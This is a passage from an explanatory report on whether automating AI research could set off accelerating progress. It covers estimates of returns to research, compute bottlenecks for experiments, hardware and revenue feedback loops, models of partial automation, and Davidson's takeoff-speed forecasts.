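If he is right, the usual measures of effort leave out an important input. When a company pays experts to write difficult problems and example answers, their work contributes to progress, but the company's headcount and compute budget may not include them. If spending on data has grown faster than spending on staff and chips, effort has grown faster than measured and the true r is lower than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data, so the size of the error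 is unknown.

The argument also affects how well past progress predicts future progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers can gain from filtering only once, because a clean dataset has little left to remove. Data for later training may be easier to keep producing. Much of it now consists of environments in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, and AI systems could help design these. Millidge's claim would therefore weaken the case for acceleration most if good data continued to require people. If AI can make the data, data production becomes another part of the feedback loop, and nobody has yet measured its returns.

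### Could experiments settle it?

Ho and Whitfill think the existing data are too flawed to show whether r is above 1, and that better statistical methods will not help much. Any measure of research effort misses some of the work that contributed ideas. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, and OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work that no company's accounts include. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would give slower growth in effort and a higher r. But it would also add many papers unrelated to language models.

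They also doubt that Jones's law holds so far outside the conditions for which Jones devised it. He was describing economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas full automation might multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The law sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested an equation that avoids this problem by having the current level of software limit how much a sudden increase in effort can achieve, but it is harder to estimate.

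Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. Researchers could measure how much progress comes from data by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, instead of trying to separate the effects of data and algorithms in published results. A company could measure how much research depends on compute by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers could make progress with less computing power.

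The last kind of experiment is expensive because checking an algorithm at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford. A company that randomised budgets would also have to give up some of its research. Cunningham and colleagues propose cheaper substitutes. A company could vary the amount of AI labour a team receives instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option is to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

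## Does the supply of computing power stop the loop or strengthen it?

AI companies have so far added researchers and chips together, so measured returns to research reflect growth in both. If AI takes over research while the stock of chips stays fixed, the number of automated researchers can keep growing, but they must share the same compute for experiments. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect the automated researchers to spend much of their time waiting for results.

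### Thinking and experiments as separate inputs

How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. They replace the workforce in Jones's law with research effort, F, which combines compute for experiments, E, with labour, L:

dA/dt = δ F^λ A^(1−β)

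F = [γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much experiments matter relative to labour. Economists call the second line a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, because the elasticity, σ, stays the same whatever the amounts of the two inputs. At σ = 0, research needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bus service needs a driver for each bus, so extra labour alone achieves nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ L^(1−γ). Above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

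The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed. The calculation weights the two inputs equally and starts with one unit of each (own arithmetic).

| σ | Labour grows 100-fold | Labour grows 10,000-fold | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

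At σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 1.8, and all later increases together add very little. A higher weight on experiments lowers every figure. If γ is two thirds, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies effort by only 1.5, 4.6 and 16 at σ = 0.5, 1 and 2. Duplication among researchers further weakens the effect on discoveries. With λ = 0.5, thirty times the effort produces discoveries about five and a half times as fast.

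Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for explosive growth in each range of σ. In terms of r and γ, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the model with a single input.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)r must exceed 1. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, so β must be negative, which means that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

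Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. The middle condition resembles the adjustment Forethought made when it halved its estimates of r to allow for a fixed stock of chips. Halving r is equivalent to setting σ to 1 and giving labour half the weight.

The condition for σ below 1 describes the very long run and does not rule out substantial acceleration before then. At σ = 0.9, effort can rise 512-fold before it reaches the ceiling, and a hundredfold rise in labour still achieves three quarters of what it would at σ = 1. A value of 0.9 would therefore allow a great deal of acceleration, though not endless acceleration, while a value of 0.5 would allow hardly any.

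### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. Their data run through 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

The method relies on relative prices. Compute became much cheaper over this period while researchers became more expensive. A company that minimises its costs responds by buying more compute per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

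ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage of a researcher and p is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company multiplies its compute per researcher by 2^σ. At σ = 1, compute per researcher doubles, and the company splits its budget between researchers and compute as before. At a higher σ, it spends a larger share on compute.

The companies shifted their budgets towards compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so a doubling of relative wages was associated with about a sixfold rise in compute per researcher. If this is right, labour can easily replace experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion as long as r is above 1.

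As leading models grow, researchers may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also estimate a second version of the model. In this version, E is a company's research compute divided by its training compute, which gives the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of its largest models. Frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies' budgets still shifted away from wages, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with labour. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, a value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, research needs labour and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, and a million more AI researchers would be of almost no use without more chips.

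Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, for every company and year. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. If the true ratio were constant, using the wrong value would not bias σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of changing that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong".

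The first estimate has better data behind it but fails a simple check. If only the raw amount of compute mattered, adding the size of the company's training runs to the regression should leave σ roughly unchanged, but σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate also depends on the method used to calculate the price of compute. An alternative method gives 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu describe as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1, while the original estimate is above it. Using only the years since 2020 gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in all these checks.

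Either figure is also hard to apply to automated research. From 2014 to 2024, compute became abundant relative to researchers. Automating research on a fixed stock of chips would do the reverse, making researchers far more abundant relative to compute than any company has experienced. Extending the figures to that situation requires assuming that σ stays constant. It may not, because companies that learned to use extra compute when it was cheap may find it harder to do without compute when it is scarce.

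### Do experiments have to keep up with the frontier?

The two estimates differ over what researchers need to learn from an experiment. Forethought argues that the compute objection leaves out the effect of better algorithms on experiments. Algorithmic improvements have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs, so the same chips could run more and more experiments.

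If this reply is correct, the bottleneck disappears from the equations. If doubling A halves the compute that each experiment needs, the same chips can support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any value of σ, because the production function has constant returns to scale. The condition for acceleration is then again that r exceeds 1.

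But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not increase the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. If it uses more efficient methods to train a better model on the same chips, an experiment at that model's scale takes as much compute as before. Forethought's reply therefore works if researchers can keep learning from models of a given capability, which take less compute to train each year, but not if they have to test every idea at the scale where they will use it.

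Researchers could get around a shortage of compute by running smaller experiments. If they can predict the outcome of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant advantage like this does not affect whether growth is explosive, because it raises the number of experiments only once. It would matter if AI researchers kept getting better at prediction, so that the experiments they needed kept getting smaller.

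Abundant labour could also go into choosing and designing experiments more carefully. A human team with a large compute budget may run an experiment because that takes less time than working out the answer. Many AI researchers with little compute could analyse each idea at length and test only the best. Nobody knows how much compute this could save. Some questions about large neural networks must be impossible to settle without training one, and if research runs into many of them, σ will be low in practice.

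### Algorithms that need scale

Past discoveries provide some evidence on how well small experiments work. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which algorithms were responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, undid individual innovations, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested improved it by less than a factor of ten, partly because their effects overlap. The combined gain was 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they had not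 tested would add less than another factor of ten. So at small scale they could explain at most a hundredfold gain, far short of the 22,000-fold gain.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. The largest contributor is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory) after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

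The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and co-authors recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, which is known as the Chinchilla result, after their model. The two rules perform about equally well in small training runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger.

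Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6 (own arithmetic).

These figures are uncertain, partly because the calculation extends the trend to training runs many orders of magnitude larger than those in the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and nobody has trained a huge LSTM to check the trend. It is also unclear which rule developers followed before Chinchilla, and the experiments provide little evidence about better data or about training after the first phase. But the gap between LSTM and transformer did widen within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the finding that the gap depends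 on scale does not rest on extrapolation.

Past evidence on whether small experiments suffice is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models to detect the transformer's growing advantage, by tracking how the gap changed with size. Researchers short of compute could do the same. But Kaplan and colleagues also extrapolated from small models, and the resulting Kaplan rule got the trend wrong and took two years to correct. Later work found that the small sizes were one reason for the error.

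### What if training runs stop growing?

Scale-dependence also weakens the loop more directly, because an algorithm's value may depend on how much compute is available for training. The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If a transformer's lead over an LSTM widens with scale, efficiency measured against the LSTM rises every year that training runs get larger, even without new discoveries. Efficiency measured against an early transformer could show no progress over the same years.

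Cunningham and colleagues report yearly gains from this research of about 2.5 times at frontier scale but 1.5 times at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, these figures would correspond to r values of about 0.83 and 0.37 (own arithmetic). A company that stopped enlarging its training runs would keep the efficiency it had already gained but lose whatever part of its yearly progress came from growth in scale. Estimates of r from years of rapid growth are therefore probably too high for a world with fixed hardware.

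The usual models have no room for this effect. They assume that capability, C, depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, C = A·T, so that a doubling of A is always worth as much as a doubling of compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T)·T

Suppose training compute T is 100 units. As A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, as in the usual model. But if A rises further to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the chips cannot make use of the better algorithms. Doubling training compute to 200 would then quadruple capability to 40,000. In the feedback loop, the elasticity of capability with respect to A drops from 1 to 0 when A reaches T, so AI researchers may keep finding better algorithms without making AI more capable.

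Cunningham and colleagues doubt that past progress shows such a limit. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that worked well on a fixed compute budget, and they could not have tested methods that needed far more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, researchers would focus on getting more out of small training runs, a shift economists call directed technical change. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

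The reply makes it hard to treat the small-scale figure of 1.5 times a year as a fixed rate, because it comes from a period when the best-funded researchers weren't focused on small-scale algorithms. But the reply doesn't show that many better small-scale algorithms exist. Academic researchers have had strong reasons to find them for years, and the transformer remains the largest gain on record even at small scale. An automated research effort on fixed hardware would probably make faster progress than the past small-scale rate but slower progress than the past frontier rate.

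The limit may not apply to the efficiency of running AI systems, which is what Ord means by A. Methods for running an existing model on fewer chips increase the number of AI systems doing research, even if no more capable model can be trained. These extra researchers would still face the shortage of experiments.

### Letting the hardware grow

More chips relieve the shortage of experiments at any value of σ, because chips can run both AI researchers and their experiments. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and give each the same compute for experiments as before. Research effort doubles even if researchers and experiment compute cannot replace each other at all.

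A growing stock of chips sets a minimum rate of progress. If σ is zero and the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it does now, research effort eventually grows at the same rate, and so does A if r = 1 (own arithmetic). Full automation would then hardly accelerate progress, but a lack of chips would not stop progress either. The minimum rate would be lower if experiments had to be as large as frontier models and companies put their new chips into ever larger models, because the number of experiments would then stay the same.

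Hardware can do more than set a floor if AI speeds up its growth. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but their order makes sense because building a second factory doesn't require a new idea, so chip production slows less than software research as discoveries get harder to make.

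The loops are connected because revenue from more capable AI pays for chips and data. Wider use of AI also generates more data. This is already happening at individual companies, and a successful company can buy more chips without raising their price much. This is harder for the whole industry, because if every company tries to buy more chips at once, chip factories have to expand first.

### Combining loops that differ in kind

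Adding up elasticities is enough to tell whether a single stock, such as A, accelerates. When chips accumulate too, there are four effects to track, because each stock affects both itself and the other. Davidson and colleagues give the general condition in their 2026 paper on innovation networks. The effects form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and that labour and experiments each account for half of research effort. A 1% rise in A then speeds up discovery by 0.75%, of which 0.5 percentage points come from the short loop (1 − β) and 0.25 from additional AI labour. Having 1% more chips speeds up discovery by 0.5%, which is λ. On the hardware side, suppose that better algorithms make new chips arrive faster by raising revenue and improving chip design, and that existing chips generate revenue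 for buying more.

| Effect on | if A rises by 1% | if the stock of chips rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The rate at which A increases | +0.75% | +0.5% |
| The rate at which the stock of chips increases | +0.2% | +0.7% |

Each stock's percentage growth rate would fall if it grew alone, since 0.75 and 0.7 are both below 1. But if A rises by 1% and the stock of chips by 0.58% together, the rate at which A increases goes up by 0.75 + 0.29 = 1.04%, and the rate at which chips increase goes up by 0.2 + 0.41 = 0.61%. Both rates rise by 1.04 times the percentage rise in their stocks. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue, and because it is above 1, both percentage growth rates go up and progress accelerates.

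With two stocks, we can tell whether progress accelerates without calculating the eigenvalue. Cunningham and colleagues derive the test for a different pair, the efficiency of training and of running AI systems. By itself, software falls short of 1 by 0.25 and chips by 0.3, and these shortfalls multiply to 0.075. Progress accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than this. Here the cross-effects are 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.1, so progress accelerates.

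The first number in the table, 0.75, depends on how the dispute about experiments is resolved. If a shortage of experiments makes extra AI labour worthless, it falls to 0.5, the eigenvalue falls to 0.93, and progress fades even with growing hardware. If better algorithms proportionally reduce the compute that experiments need, as Forethought suggests, it rises to 1 and the eigenvalue to 1.2 (own arithmetic). Growing hardware therefore makes acceleration easier to reach, but the compute bottleneck can still prevent it.

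The full version of this model by Cunningham and colleagues has five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, training compute, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. They find that acceleration could happen without better algorithms. The loop between revenue and capability accelerates by itself if more capable AI raises revenue enough, and the training compute and data bought with that revenue raise capability enough.

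Estimating the condition would require five more elasticities, and evidence on the first, the effect of capability on economic output, is thin. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies' revenue has nevertheless grown about threefold a year, but revenue is an imperfect measure of the loop because investors provide much of the money the companies spend. Investors' expectations can expand the supply of chips well before AI earns enough to pay for them, and the supply could shrink again if those expectations fall.

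### Why the hardware loops are slower

The eigenvalue shows whether growth speeds up, but not when. If every chip factory took twice as long to build, new chips would arrive at half the rate. The percentages in the table, and therefore the eigenvalue, could stay the same, but the acceleration would take longer.

A company can install a better algorithm on all its chips almost at once, but a better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. Expanding production takes even longer because it requires new factories, machines and power supplies. The economic loop can't continue until customers adopt the improved AI and pay for it, or investors believe that they will. A software loop could therefore repeat many times before the first improvement leads to better or more plentiful hardware.

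The world's stock of AI chips already grows about as fast as A does on the older estimates, but mostly because spending has risen steeply, not because AI has helped to design or build the chips. Spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy for ever. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Basil Halperin on the possibility that productivity will grow too slowly to finance further increases, so that AI companies "run out of GDP". Unless AI raises output considerably before then, the supply of chips would grow more slowly just as the loop came to depend on it.

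Progress can still be fast even if it is slower than it would otherwise be. In a 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors is. They also find that bottlenecks do not change this outcome if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a substantial condition, because it assumes that AI keeps taking over whatever work is holding up the rest.

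People also have more opportunity to intervene with factories and data centres than with software. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

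## What happens while AI does only part of the research?

The threshold r > 1 applies to a loop in which AI systems do all of the research. Before that point, people still do some of the tasks, and those tasks limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of programming and then ten weeks of judging what the results mean. If AI does the programming instantly, the project still takes ten weeks, so it is only twice as fast, and an even better AI programmer would not speed it up further. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the total depends increasingly on the tasks that do not improve as other tasks get faster.

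In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones identifies three factors that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. (Charles Jones, who proposed the law of idea production, is a different person.) Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, builds a feedback loop from the same three factors.

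### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli represents research as a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α, called its capability. Its efficiency, ν, is the amount of work it does on such a task per unit of inference compute. With a fixed stock of inference compute, Z, AI supplies X = νZ units of labour, measured in human researchers.

The research tasks are complements, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Here σ describes how easily work on one task can replace work on another, whereas in the previous section it described how easily labour can replace experiments.

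A company that wants as much research as possible will move people to the tasks that AI cannot do, provided it has enough AI labour for the others. Research effort is then

F = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L is the number of human researchers. If AI labour is too scarce to cover all the tasks that AI can do, some people stay on those tasks and F is simply L + X. Research effort therefore has two ceilings:

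F ≤ L + X

F ≤ L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The first is the total amount of labour. The second comes from letting AI labour grow without limit. Because σ is below 1, X has a negative exponent, so its term goes to zero and only the human term is left.

The table gives research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone. The figures were calculated for this report using Tadepalli's formula and his baseline σ of 0.61.

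| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, the first tenfold supply of AI labour achieves most of what any amount could achieve. With only ten AI researchers per human, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% achieves almost nothing, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

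The last column depends heavily on σ. As σ approaches 0, the caps in the first two rows fall from 5.9 to 2 and from 366 to 10. At that limit, extra AI work can't make up for a shortage of human work, but people can still concentrate on the tasks that remain. With half the tasks automated, they have twice as much time for each of the others. Nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes his value from models of the wider economy, which use figures between 0.5 and 0.67. Even within that range, the cap at 90% automation varies from 100 to about 1,070 (own arithmetic).

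### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

To close the loop, Tadepalli lets both efficiency and capability improve with the level of AI technology, A:

ν = c A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

A one per cent rise in A increases efficiency by η per cent and reduces the share of tasks left to people by μ per cent. A follows Jones's law, so its percentage growth rate is δ F^λ A^(−β).

We can now put each ceiling into the growth rate. If the supply of AI labour is the limit, research effort eventually rises in proportion to A^η, and the growth rate in proportion to A^(λη−β). If the tasks left to people are the limit, research effort rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the growth rate in proportion to A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β). In the long run, research effort follows whichever ceiling rises more slowly. Acceleration lasts only if both exponents in the growth rate are positive:

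- Efficiency condition: λη > β
- Capability condition: λμ > (1−σ)β

The efficiency condition generalizes the familiar threshold. If we measure A by the efficiency of running AI systems, η is 1 and the condition is r > 1. The capability condition then becomes μ > (1−σ)/r. At r = 1.2 and σ = 0.61, μ must exceed 0.325, so each doubling of A must let AI take over at least a fifth of the tasks left to people. As σ approaches 0, the required fraction rises to 44% (own arithmetic).

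Faster progress in either efficiency or capability cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Greater efficiency adds labour only to tasks AI can already do, so the tasks left to people still limit research. A more capable AI can do more tasks, but the same chips must be spread across them. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to the population growth that sustains progress in Charles Jones's theory. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays constant, and progress slows even if they can do almost every task. His calibration suggests that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint.

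In this model, the share of research left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, yet progress can still accelerate without limit. This depends on each doubling of A removing the same fraction of the remaining human tasks. If 5% of tasks always needed people, perhaps because they require judgement about which ideas are worth trying, research effort could never exceed about 2,170 times the human level at σ = 0.61, or 20 times as σ approaches 0 (own arithmetic). Acceleration would have to end in both cases, but research effort could grow much more before then at the higher σ.

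The model also keeps part of the assumption Tadepalli set out to remove. He doubts that enough weak researchers can match a strong one, but within each task he still treats better work as equivalent to more work. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. An AI system with better research taste than any person would therefore count only as a more efficient one. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of experiments could still stop a loop that satisfies both conditions.

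### When AI picks the easy discoveries first

In Tadepalli's model, AI keeps contributing to every task that it can do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead treat research as a stock of discoveries that researchers can make only once. They compare it to an apple tree. A person can reach every apple, while a robot works more cheaply but reaches only the low branches. If the robot can reach a share q of the apples, the share left on the tree is

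q e^(−h x_H − k x_A) + (1−q) e^(−h x_H)

Here x_H is spending on people and x_A is spending on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks on their own. Per unit of spending, people find apples at rate h and agents find them at rate k.

Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast as people for the same money, so h is 1 and k is 5. After a tenth of a unit of spending, agents alone leave 84% of the apples and people alone leave 90%. After a full unit, agents leave 60% and people leave 37%. The best plan is to spend about a fifth of a unit on agents, which leaves 75% of the apples, and then spend the rest of the money on people (own arithmetic).

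After the switch, people remove apples at the same percentage rate as they would have without agents, but from a better starting point. A new generation of agents therefore produces a jump in progress, not a lasting acceleration. Running an agent twice also does not achieve twice as much. If it has done a week of human work on a problem, it may have almost nothing left to contribute in the second week. New agents arrive so often that the jumps may merge into a smooth trend.

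Most models represent the state of research with one number, such as A, so ten shallow discoveries can leave researchers in the same position as one deep discovery. The two cases differ in the apple-picking model, because the shallow discoveries use up what agents can reach and the deep one does not.

Some evidence supports this pattern. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new training method devised by people, saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty describe two contributions by AI systems that saved about 1% each by using software and memory more efficiently. But agents have found larger improvements elsewhere. Google's AlphaEvolve system sped up one important calculation in the training of the company's Gemini models by 23%.

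Cunningham and colleagues cite a more direct test that METR published in July 2026, using the same training problem. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The test supports the prediction that returns to agents fall quickly, but it covers only one problem and the agents' results come from a single run.

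The limit also moves as agents improve. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, the agents' contribution to such problems was worth about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, so even the current limit is uncertain.

### Can the robots grow taller?

The apple-picking model can represent self-improvement if the apples are discoveries about AI itself. Each generation of agents picks everything within reach, and the total harvest so far determines how high the next generation can reach. Progress sustains itself if an extra centimetre of reach yields enough new apples to raise the next generation's reach by more than another centimetre.

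The condition depends on how many apples are at the robots' current height. Robots could grow quickly through a dense part of the tree and stop at a sparse part, even with plenty of apples above it. People could help them across the gap, because the apples people pick also make the next robots taller. Tadepalli's model has no such gaps, because each doubling of A automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks.

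The apple-picking model leaves out Tadepalli's efficiency condition. Tadepalli points out that it treats AI labour as abundant, so agents always have enough compute to pick the apples they can reach. The model also sets aside how AI makes human researchers more productive, which would change the rate of progress as well as its level. Cunningham and Shetty expect this effect to matter less than replacement in the long run, but they are not sure which is larger now.

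### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall because AI improves only some components of an AI system, which produces the growth spurts described earlier. When the compute costs of two processes add up, overall efficiency in the model by Cunningham and colleagues satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI helps to improve only A₂. Further gains in A₂ matter less as it gets larger, so the loop has to overcome these diminishing returns as well as the growing difficulty of research. While A₁ and A₂ are equal, overall progress accelerates only if the rate at which A₂ increases rises by more than 1.5% for each 1% rise in A₂, rather than by more than 1%. As A₂ becomes much larger than A₁, the requirement approaches 2% (own arithmetic from their condition). AI's contribution to the loop also approaches zero, because AI hardly becomes more capable as A₂ rises.

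Tadepalli's capability condition describes when AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough to keep the acceleration going. If AI takes them over too slowly, the acceleration ends and the result is a growth spurt.

Which components improve first probably depends on how much time and money researchers need to check the results. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be more useful for making a finished model run faster, or for finding better ways to prompt it, than for designing new architectures. Cunningham and Shetty make a similar point about pre-training, where a team may need a long and expensive experiment to learn whether a change works at full scale. If they are right, AI may help most by reducing the cost of running AI systems. That would help meet Tadepalli's efficiency condition but do less to enable AI to perform new research tasks.

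### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The condition for accelerating algorithmic progress depends only on narrow capabilities, so an AI company could meet it while its systems remained poor at most jobs.

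Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose the elasticities around the narrow loop add up to 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If each 1% rise in A also reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to A by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and their growth slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up (own arithmetic).

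One reason for such a difference is that an AI system can try a change to an algorithm, measure the result and try again, but may lack comparable data for work whose quality is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine solutions to old problems in mathematics and advances in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

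They acknowledge that the division is too clean. Software and mathematics are useful outside AI research, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy. A narrow system might also discover something that removes the division, such as a method that lets AI learn new work from very few examples while in use. One such discovery might be enough, even if most algorithmic improvements don't have this effect.

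The distinction also matters for the hardware loops, because in this model the revenue that pays for more chips comes from broad capabilities. A purely narrow acceleration would have to rely mainly on existing chips or on new ones funded by investors' expectations, so it would be more likely to be limited by too few experiments. But the capabilities that help most in AI research include programming, which companies already sell, so the two loops are unlikely to separate completely.

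### From 20% to 100% automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was an influential earlier attempt to estimate how long partial automation would last. It measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the change within a year if they made it a priority, and that there was enough compute to run AI in place of everyone doing the tasks.

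Davidson divided the problem into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, though he considered anything from ten to 100 million plausible. The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows through better algorithms, better chips and higher spending.

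A simple calculation that assumed no help from AI gave about eight years. A fuller model of human investment, which included more of the obstacles, gave about twelve. Davidson then let AI take over tasks gradually as effective compute rose, which sped up software and hardware research and increased the money available for training. In his best-guess scenario, this partial automation cut the time from about twelve years to about five.

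He then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median fell to 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Part of the drop came from cases where fully capable AI is relatively easy to train. In those cases, the gap between 20% and 100% is smaller, and developers can cross much of it by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips.

These figures cover tasks across the whole economy. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was 4.3 years and the 80% interval 1.6 to 14.6 years. The time is longer for research because the count starts earlier, when AI is doing less to speed up progress. Davidson assumed that research was somewhat easier to automate, so AI reaches 20% of research tasks sooner. By the time it reaches 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it may already be doing much of the research.

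Davidson adjusted the simulation's results for his final forecast to allow for sudden advances and for delays in training and using AI. He kept a median of about three years for the wider economy but widened the 80% range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

Some of the inputs now look out of date. Davidson put software progress at roughly one doubling a year, while his later report with Eth for Forethought assumed one every six months. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold on the older estimates, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. At that rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years (own arithmetic) even without further help from AI, rather than the eight years in Davidson's simple calculation. But he expected growth to slow once the largest training runs used a large share of the world's chips, so the recent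 rate may not last across the whole gap.

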